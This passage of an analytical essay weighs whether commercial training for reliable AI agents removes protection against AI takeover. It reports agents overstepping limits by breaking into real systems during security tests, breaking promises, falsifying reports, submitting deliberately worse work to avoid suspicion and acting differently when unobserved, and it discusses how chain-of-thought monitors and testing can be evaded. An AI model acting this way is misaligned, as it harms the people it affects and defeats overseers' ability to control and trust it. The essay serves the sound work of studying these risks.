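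Consistency is the exception, because it has hardly improved even though a developer can measure it just by rerunning a task. Either developers have not made it a target, as Rabanser and colleagues suspect, or it is harder to train than to measure. SAP's attempt to reward consistency directly produced only small gains, which gives some support to the second explanation. Refunds are a similar but smaller puzzle. An airline would notice a wrong refund amount, and a program could check it, but wrong amounts are still the agents' most common breach of the rules, even though the newest models break the rules much less often overall.

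Some of these gains might have come without commercial pressure on reliability. Robustness and safety, like calibration, generally improved with model size, and developers would have built larger models anyway. The steep growth in software horizons also reflects new capability as much as reliability.

Of the gaps in reliability, judgement could be the best test of commercial pressure over the next year or two. Developers want it for their own research agents as well as for customers, but they have no quick way to score it. In a year, models went from clearly below METR's bar for evaluation design to slightly above it, without the kind of automatic marking that drove progress in code.

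## Abilities a takeover would need that customers do not pay for

Developers have made most of their progress on tasks that a program can grade. Premise 5 holds only if the reliability gained on those tasks carries over to the abilities a takeover needs, including some that customers don't ask for and programs don't grade. For example, an agent could keep a firm's accounts for a year without an error and still get caught the first time it had to hide something from the firm.

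### Sorting the abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that would make a misaligned AI dangerous, including hacking, deception, political strategy, long-term planning, and the ability to escape, earn money and rent computers to run more AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, lists seven, which also include delegating tasks and working out what people believe. According to the report, experts do not agree on which combination of abilities would be enough, or at what level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a superintelligent AI might gather resources and skills, gain influence through propaganda, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower humanity.

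These lists group abilities by how dangerous they are, not by who would pay for them, so the last column of the table is a judgement about the market.

| Ability | Who names it | Demand from ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long projects and recovering from errors | Shevlane and colleagues; *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Bought directly |
| Software and security work | Shevlane and colleagues; *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Bought directly |
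| Managing other agents | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Bought directly |
| Modelling what people believe and want | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | By-product of conversation and customer service |
| Strategic planning among rivals | Shevlane and colleagues | By-product of business advice and general reasoning |
| Sustained concealment | Shevlane and colleagues; *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None, and developers train against it |
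| Coordination between copies against their operators | Karnofsky; Shevlane and colleagues | None, and developers train against it |
| Acting against active opposition | Shevlane and colleagues; *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Little |
| Surviving without a paying host | Shevlane and colleagues; *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None |

Persuasion appears on all three lists and is harder to classify. Advertisers and sales teams pay for agents that can persuade people to buy things, but they have no use for one that can turn an engineer against an employer.

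Customers do not pay for an agent's ability to deceive its operators, but they may pay for most of the abilities that such deception requires. *AI Deception* (2025) breaks deception down into perceiving a situation, planning and carrying out the plan. These include understanding other minds, long-term planning and using tools, which all help an agent do honest work. Customers even pay for some secrecy. A bank's agent has to keep one client's affairs from another, and a purchasing agent should not tell a supplier the highest price its employer would pay. But an agent plotting against its operators would have to hide its plan from people who own the computers, hold the logs and can retrain the model.

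Shevlane and colleagues also point out that an AI could get some missing abilities from users, hired workers or other AI systems. An agent that writes clumsy letters could pay someone to write better ones. Hiring people to help with concealment is riskier, because any of them might talk.

Suppose a 100-step plan has 90 ordinary steps and 10 that depend on concealment, and the agent can't repair its mistakes. If it gets 99% of the ordinary steps and 90% of the concealment steps right, the plan succeeds 14% of the time. If commercial training raises its success rate on ordinary steps to 99.9%, the plan succeeds 32% of the time, and even perfect ordinary work would raise this only to 35%. If the training that achieved 99.9% also halved the mistakes in concealment, the plan would succeed 55% of the time. Commercial training therefore removes some protection even if it doesn't improve concealment,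 and how much more it removes depends on how much it does.

### One competence or many

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the simplest evidence that competence is general. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises these figures, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything.

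Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, but an ability that a takeover needs and no customer wants would lag behind only in the contingent world.

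The analysis found slight evidence for the contingent world. After allowing for general ability, Claude models were unusually good at agent tasks and unusually weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. This second pattern was only borderline statistically significant.

Training a model on one kind of work and testing it on another separates the two explanations better. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model from the Qwen family on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and browsers, but no software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to make changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of its runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, so the model seems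 to have carried a habit of checking its work from office tasks to coding. But the researchers trained only one model and reported no significance test. They also did not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of an earlier stage in which the model learned to imitate a stronger one.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained a larger open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, October 2026). The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. One of these requires building complete systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, far longer than any of the training tasks, and the model went from completing one of its 20 tasks to completing five. That result is weak evidence on its own, but the combined improvement across the six benchmarks was very unlikely to be due to chance.

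Before training, the model had usually come close. On one benchmark, half of its failed runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it dropped fewer requirements and broke less of the existing software. It also built its own checks when it had no answer to compare with. When asked for a program to unpack compressed files, it first wrote one to compress them, so that it could check whether a file was unchanged after being compressed and unpacked. The researchers conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming.

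This is good evidence that reliability carries over between kinds of paid work, though both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and benefits if a small set of them teaches general skills. It also weakens the idea that an agent would have no way to check its work outside its job, because an agent that can write its own tests could still write them there. But the tests worked because the tasks had precise specifications and the computer responded the same way every time, and neither is true of hiding from a security team.

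### Verifiable work and judgement

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects AI's abilities to stay uneven. In a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she gave several reasons. Developers have no good training signal for tasks like business strategy. Some work is physical, and some depends on knowledge that nobody can paste into a prompt, such as which colleague can approve an exception. In some settings, such as war, AI normally faces people who are trying to make it fail, which rarely happens in a laboratory.

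Most of these obstacles apply to a takeover. A secret campaign would give slow and ambiguous feedback, depend on knowing particular people and organisations, and face opponents. Toner's claim is about the order in which abilities arrive, and she stresses that unevenness is compatible with great disruption and with AI eventually beating people at most things.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far training on checkable work carries over to open-ended work. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the scoring. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and another on conversation, with answers scored by a second model trained on human preferences. The conversation column gives the share of open-ended exchanges in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a standard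 opponent's.

| Training | Mathematics test | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems with an automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation scored by a preference model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on questions with checkable answers improved conversation, but only partly. Another model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, still won only 30.3% of the time, so more of the same training did not close the gap. Transfer in the other direction was almost complete, since the conversation model did nearly as well at mathematics without ever seeing a correct answer. Some competence is clearly general, but some qualities improve much only when training rewards them. The models were small, though, and an AI judge's preferences in conversation are a rough proxy for judgement.

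The strongest models are uneven in the same way. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. These results suggest that judgement does not improve as much as software skill. The two abilities do not seem wholly separate, though, because the evaluation designs that METR scored in November had improved noticeably within a year.

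Skills learned in paid work therefore seem to transfer only partly. Habits such as checking work and tracking requirements carry over well, but agents improve more slowly at judging what matters when nothing signals success. Agents will likely become much better at modeling people and planning strategically as a by-product of paid work, partly because developers reward good conversation directly. Better memory and planning should also help agents conceal their actions and coordinate against operators, but they will probably lag in skills that only practice teaches, such as judging how much a human overseer has noticed.

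Toner also describes the opposite view, that AI able to automate AI research would fix AI's remaining weaknesses, and she allows that it may be right. This is a serious objection for most abilities. But someone has to choose to fix a weakness, and no developer wants its models to get better at hiding things from it. Automated research would make models better at this only as a side effect, or if the AI doing the research were already misaligned.

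### What tests of the unpaid abilities have found

There is little direct evidence on the abilities that customers do not pay for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

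Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". It comes from seven assessments, more than for any other property, but it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. They rated autonomous replication, in which an AI sets up and maintains copies of itself, only "speculative", because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. They also suspect that their sample leans towards striking positive results, since those attract more attention.

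These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the abilities are. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Researchers can't responsibly let a model try to escape into the real world, so the most dangerous abilities may never get a realistic test. An ability could be present for some time before anyone could show it convincingly.

Reviewers disagree about whether models know when they are in a test. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence slightly against it, because the studies could not rule out that models had memorised facts about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. It had newer evidence and used a looser standard, counting what a model outputs regardless of how it knows. The looser standard is probably the right one for an overseer, because a model that behaves differently in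 a test misleads its testers whatever the cause.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reported that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. It also cited tests in which models deceived their overseers or acted to save another model from deletion, though customers had not asked for loyalty between models. These tests show that a model will sometimes side with another AI, but not that a thousand copies could keep a joint plan secret for months.

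AI agents, at least those running on older models, are also bad at earning money. Toner recounts Anthropic's experiment in which Claude ran a small shop for its staff. It showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss without looking up their price, and sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An agent that ran its own affairs this way could not pay for its own computing for long. Newer models would probably do better, and shopkeeping is a skill customers do want. But a rogue agent would also have to earn its money while its former owners and perhaps the police were looking for it.

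Most of this evidence shows whether a model can do something once, in a test. Premise 5 is about how reliably a model could do it for weeks, and there is almost no direct evidence of this for any of the abilities that customers do not pay for.

### Thinking without writing it down

One ability that would help with concealment, reasoning without writing anything down, does have a measured trend. Current models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. People or monitoring software can read this text, so an agent that plans something harmful in writing may expose itself. A model's ability to reason without writing therefore limits how much it could plan unseen.

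Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and reasoning about deception. Each model had to answer without writing any reasoning first. They used METR's method to estimate each model's 50% time horizon. They had measured human completion times for some benchmarks and used a Claude model's estimates for the others.

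GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, so the horizon could be growing by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 a year. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the least written reasoning that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question, and on that scale the horizon doubled every 437 days. Greenblatt had earlier put Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, doubling every nine months. That result is not independent, because Greenblatt also co-wrote the study and let Opus 4.5 estimate the human times.

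The ability to reason without writing has grown more slowly than other skills because customers have little reason to pay for it. A firm that wants a better answer can let the model write out more of its reasoning, which has been the cheapest way to get harder problems right. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Firms still have some commercial reason to want unwritten reasoning, since writing takes computing time and makes users wait. In the METR study that Ward and colleagues use for comparison, the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time with written reasoning doubled about every 182 days. At these rates, the length of tasks models can handle grows fourfold in a year with written reasoning and twofold without it, so agents increasingly rely on text that someone could read to do their hardest work. This protects people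 only as long as the text reflects what drives the agent's decisions.

Three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Ward and colleagues think it is probably too little time to work out a long-term plan to gain power or cooperate secretly with other copies. A three-minute horizon also means only a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. An agent that had to make ten such judgements, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, would get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts. It would do better on easier judgements, and most moments in a long deception may be easy.

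The researchers do not claim that current models hide their reasoning. They regard their figure as a lower bound, because a model may do worse when forced to answer in an unfamiliar way. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. A developer could speed this up by having models reason in internal numbers instead of words, perhaps to save money. That would remove much of the readable text at once, so ordinary cost-cutting could produce an ability that nobody asked for.

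### Who else pays

Ordinary firms want agents that resist being tricked, but armed forces also want agents that act against an opponent who fights back. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. For defense, Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that watch its networks and automatically act against intruders. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), an official says that vulnerable agents would make matters worse by giving attackers something new to attack.

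Military demand for agents extends beyond computer networks. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool for planning strikes. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were hurrying to set up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. Much of this is still a plan, and military buyers may get dependable agents later than firms do, because an enemy will look for ways to make the agents fail.

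Military funding could bring training feedback as well as demand. Armed forces already hold exercises in which one side attacks a practice network and the other defends it, and developers could train agents on who wins, much as they train coding agents on tests. The agents would get practice against active opponents, which commercial work hardly provides. A commander would still punish an agent for deceiving its own side, but much of the skill of staying unnoticed on an enemy's network would also help an agent stay unnoticed on its own side's network. Intelligence agencies have the same reasons to buy such skills and disclose far less, so the size of this demand is unknown.

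Civilian firms pay security testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and some also want to know whether their own staff would notice. These clients, too, can tell exactly whether an attack worked. AI companies already sell models for this work, and the break-ins during tests in 2026 showed that agents can get into real systems without being reliable in general.

AI developers are probably the most important of these buyers. An agent running their research projects would need to stay coherent over long tasks, exercise judgement without quick feedback, and direct many other agents. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, so this demand was still unmet in June. An agent that could do this work would already have computers to run on and other models to train, with someone else paying the bills, so a takeover would depend less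 on its ability to escape, earn money or survive alone. Of the abilities customers do not pay for, the most important would then be concealment from the people it works for.

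## Whether training for reliability makes agents easier to control

An agent has reason to hide things from its operators only if its goals differ from theirs. If the training that makes agents reliable also keeps them doing what people want, losing the protection of their unreliability matters much less.

An agent is controllable to the extent that it follows instructions, behaves predictably, accepts interruption and correction, and behaves the same when nobody is watching. Commercial pressure probably improves some of these much more than others, because customers can see whether an agent followed an instruction but not how it behaves when nobody is watching.

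### What the market punishes

People who expect agents to stay under control argue that disobedience is bad for business. An agent that ignores a spending limit or locks its user out of a computer costs that user money. They conclude that developers will either solve the problem or try hard and fail so visibly that few customers trust agents with anything important. The argument relies on how customers would react to disobedient agents, not on the assumption that future agents will be obedient because current ones mostly are.

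Disobedience may already be part of what limits how useful agents are. If so, developers have a stronger incentive to solve alignment than pessimists thought, but the problem is also harder than optimists thought, because developers have not yet solved it despite that incentive. The public might still draw the wrong lesson, for example by blaming careless companies for an unsolved technical problem.

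Commercial developers could keep agents correctable even if agents become harder to control as they improve. Suppose that each time the time horizon doubles, an agent needs twice as much training to remain correctable, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings, the share of training needed for correctability has risen by a factor of (2 ÷ 1.5)^10, or about 18. A developer that starts at 0.1% would then need 1.8%, which it could easily manage. One that starts at 3% would need 53%, and would probably do less than that if its rivals devoted a smaller share. Both growth rates are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

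The main objection is that customers punish only disobedience that they notice and that harms them. An agent managing someone's money might work out, without being asked, how to fool a bank's fraud detector, and use this to get its user's payments approved. The user would see payments go through without trouble and be pleased. If the trick saves $50 a month and has a 1% chance each month of costing the user $1,000, the user is $40 a month better off on average. Customers would prefer this agent to an obedient one, and the agent would have learned about weaknesses in the financial system that it could later use for its own ends.

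Commercial pressure can even cause disobedience. A shopping agent might leave out the cheapest offer because the platform that runs it earns a commission on a more expensive one. The user never sees the cheapest offer, so they have no reason to complain.

Testing is also easier while models stay fixed. A developer can check a model before selling it and expect every copy to behave much like the one it tested. If future agents keep learning on the job, their behaviour could drift from what the developer tested, and an agent might have a plausible excuse for each small act of disobedience.

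The disagreement depends partly on whether fixing mild disobedience also fixes the dangerous kind. Without any training to accept correction, agents would probably start disabling shutdown scripts or changing users' passwords, and the resulting complaints would give developers examples to train against. An agent that waited to disobey until it had enough power would not give them such examples in time.

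### Following instructions

The market argument is most convincing about instructions, because the newest agents obey the airline's rules on τ-bench much better than earlier ones did. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the most capable model from each company had the highest compliance score, so greater skill did not come with less obedience. They examined whole conversations, not just the final bookings, so a correct booking could not make up for a broken rule.

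*Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that intelligence and obedience are independent qualities. An AI could plan arbitrarily complex work and still be fully obedient, without any inherent love for humanity, as long as it applied people's intent sensibly in new situations. This is encouraging, but if the two are independent, developers can't expect more skill to bring more obedience and have to train for obedience separately.

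Training for reliability can make agents less obedient. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores an agent's attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores highly. An agent can score well by doing what its developer intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call the second reward-seeking. Both kinds of agent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

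In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, developed a way to tell them apart. Their work had three steps.

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
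2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each copy used the style.

The basic measure is:

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users don't − rate of style A when users prefer A and the grader doesn't

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, a model that always follows users scores −1, and a model that ignores both scores 0. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds to compare styles a model uses often with styles it rarely uses. They taught the preferences through documents because a model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They also had to give two parties opposing preferences, because in an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred a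 certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think this copy had learned its role less well than the others.

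They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. These versions had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The checkpoints' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

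In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then could finish its programming task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the opposite. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A similar gap appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators. A customer who measured reliability by finished tasks would have preferred the version that broke its promises.

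The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training than o3, or something about o3's tasks may have encouraged reward-seeking. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

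Whether training for reliability makes agents easier to control probably depends partly on flaws in the grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, such as a chance for the model to tamper with its score or grade its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on tests were more sensitive to what the grader would reward. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Customers don't want software that passes its tests and fails in use, so developers have a commercial reason to fix these loopholes, but they can fix only the ones they find.

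### Behaving predictably

Recent agents are better calibrated, which makes them more predictable in one important way. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models stayed well calibrated even as tasks became more complex. But most models used less predictable amounts of computing on GAIA's harder tasks, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions. Both findings concern how well an agent does its assigned task and how much computing it uses. Even if an agent correctly estimates a 95% chance of finishing, people can't tell from that estimate how it will finish or what rules it may break on the way.

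Reward-seeking makes a model's behaviour harder to predict because the behaviour depends on what the model expects to be rewarded, which people can't see. An overseer who tested the late o3 checkpoint while it expected the grader to reward honesty would have predicted that it would break its promise 9% of the time. If that expectation changed, the actual rate would be almost ten times the prediction, even with the same instructions and task.

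Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, for the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. This matters for reliability because customers want agents that cope with many kinds of work, and varied training is the obvious way to produce them.

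A simplified example shows how variety can have this effect. Each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores. If a trait raises an attempt's score by a third, the odds of finding it in an attempt (the share with it divided by the share without it) also grow by a third each round. One trait is a trick that works on only one kind of task and starts out in 10% of attempts. Another is a habit of thinking about the grader, which works on every task and starts out in one attempt in a million. The developer can run at most 50 rounds.

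| Training | Share with the trick after 50 rounds | Share with the grader habit after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds on one kind of task | Nearly 100% | 64% |
| 5 rounds on each of ten kinds of task | 32% | 64% |

In this example, variety helps the grader habit indirectly, by giving the trick less practice while every round still reinforces the habit. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

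Researchers have begun to check this kind of mathematics inside models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait:

change in average trait = effect of selection + change in the trait as it is passed on

During a short run of training on school mathematics problems, the researchers kept the second term at zero, so any change in a trait had to come from selection. A trait's initial correlation with higher scores was associated with whether it later became more or less common, but the size of the change varied by trait. The traits were features of the model's internal activity with no particular meaning, so the experiment supports the equation but provides little evidence about reward-seeking itself.

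Varied training should also favour good habits, such as checking one's work and asking what the user meant, because these too help on many kinds of task. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest effort mainly where the grader makes mistakes, because elsewhere doing the job properly scores at least as well as pleasing the grader. Graders are less dependable for office work and research than for programming, so training agents for those jobs will probably give reward-seeking more of an advantage.

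### Accepting interruption and correction

Customers pay for agents that keep going when something goes wrong, but these agents can also keep going when there are signs that they should stop. Four break-ins during security tests at Anthropic are the best-documented example. Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

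In each case, Anthropic had given the model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target's computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of what the models did. It also altered the evidence and reran parts of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

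| Model | What it did | What happened when there was reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public store for Python software and used a password from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security firm's database | In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, having decided that it was in a copy of the whole internet | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns |
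| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | In reruns, it attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems | It did so after it had been unable to abort the task |

Anthropic identified recklessness, meaning that the models kept working on their task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

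These agents did not disobey as the Replit agent did. They kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. A customer who wants a long task finished would be impressed by their persistence. Better instructions would have helped, especially with Opus 4.7, but developers can't list every system an agent must leave alone.

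The misconfiguration does not explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a model of how training could produce this kind of recklessness. An agent chooses between finishing its task and another objective, which could be staying within its permissions. Copies survive only if they make the choice that the situation rewards, and all of them face the same situation at once. If p is how often the situation rewards finishing the task and f is how often copies choose to finish it, then, leaving out a constant:

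long-run growth = p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f, the share of tasks an agent finishes, equals p, the share in which finishing is rewarded. If people reward finishing nine times out of ten and holding back once, the most successful agents also hold back about one time in ten. If a practice environment rewards only finished tasks, p is 1 and the most successful agents never hold back. They would then not hold back in a customer's systems either, even when that is the right choice.

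Developers can add training situations in which the right choice is to stop, and there are signs that this works. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a separate test, adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning. But 30% is still high, and the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in this test, so the result doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

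The break-ins are also weak evidence of how agents respond to shutdown. No person messaged the models while they worked, so nobody tried to interrupt them. *Signals in the Noise* cited tests in which models acted to save another model from deletion, but an agent that protects another in a test might still stop when its own operator tells it to. Commercial demand should help make agents easier to stop, because customers want a stop button that works. It would help less if an agent had learned to expect interruptions only in certain settings.

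Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may not correct a reward-seeking model, because penalising it may only teach it what graders reward in that setting and leave its underlying preference unchanged. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question whether such models are harder to align. The case for expecting trouble is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later. A model that sought reward for its own sake might be easy to correct for as long as people controlled the reward.

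### Behaving the same when unobserved

The market argument is weakest for behaviour that nobody sees, because customers can't punish it. A reward-seeking agent may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ties such an agent's behaviour to what its developers intended.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, found signs worth a closer look in 9.2 million of them and discovered no further incident as bad as the four break-ins. None of the models involved had tried to conceal evidence. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 afterwards whether it might have caused harm, the model was more willing to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer, whereas an honest agent would have given the same answer either way.

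Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was concealing what it had done, on a small scale and apparently to get a good score. This makes the break-ins less reassuring, because the models there may have had nothing to gain by hiding.

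Such differences are hard to test for because the tester is always an observer. OpenAI reported that by the end of training one model for capability, the model's reasoning about how it was being tested had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in a test. A model may also reason wrongly about a test, recognising that it concerns safety but concluding that following a dangerous instruction will be rewarded.

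A model may also take the grader into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic detected signs of this in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Reading internal activity could eventually show whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, but Anthropic describes its own evidence of this kind from the break-ins as weak.

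### Reliable pursuit of the wrong goal

Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent can still have the wrong goal, and this follows from how they score agents. None of their measures of consistency, robustness and calibration tests whether the agent is trying to do what its user wants. An agent that always finished the task and always sent a copy of the customer's files to someone else could score perfectly on all three.

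Only their safety score could catch the copying, and only if the user had made a rule against it and the judge could see it. The researchers also worry that a company might use high reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

Testing may even favour misaligned agents that are reliable. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 are well-behaved, ten misbehave at random in 1% of their runs, and ten misbehave only when nobody is watching. A developer watches each model for 1,000 runs and rejects any that misbehaves. Each model that misbehaves at random has about one chance in 23,000 of passing. The ten that misbehave only when unwatched all pass, because they behave well during the test, and their share rises from 10% of the candidates to about 11% of the approved models.

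A reliable agent with the wrong goal would also be harder to catch with monitors that look for unusual behaviour, as many do. Copying files to an outside address stands out if an agent does it in three runs out of 1,000, but looks like part of the procedure if it happens in every run. Once investigators suspect something, however, consistency helps them because they can rerun the task and see the behaviour again, whereas an erratic agent's misbehaviour may never recur under examination.

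Reward-seeking agents are still at least somewhat erratic. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, or playing down faults in their work. It describes this misalignment as still "somewhat incoherent". Agents that pursued the same aims more coherently would give people fewer warning signs like these.

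The break-ins are an early example of consistent reasoning misleading a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards caught two of the three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's persistent claims that everything was simulated. A rule against uploading software to the public internet would have worked regardless of what the model wrote.

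## How soon the protection could go

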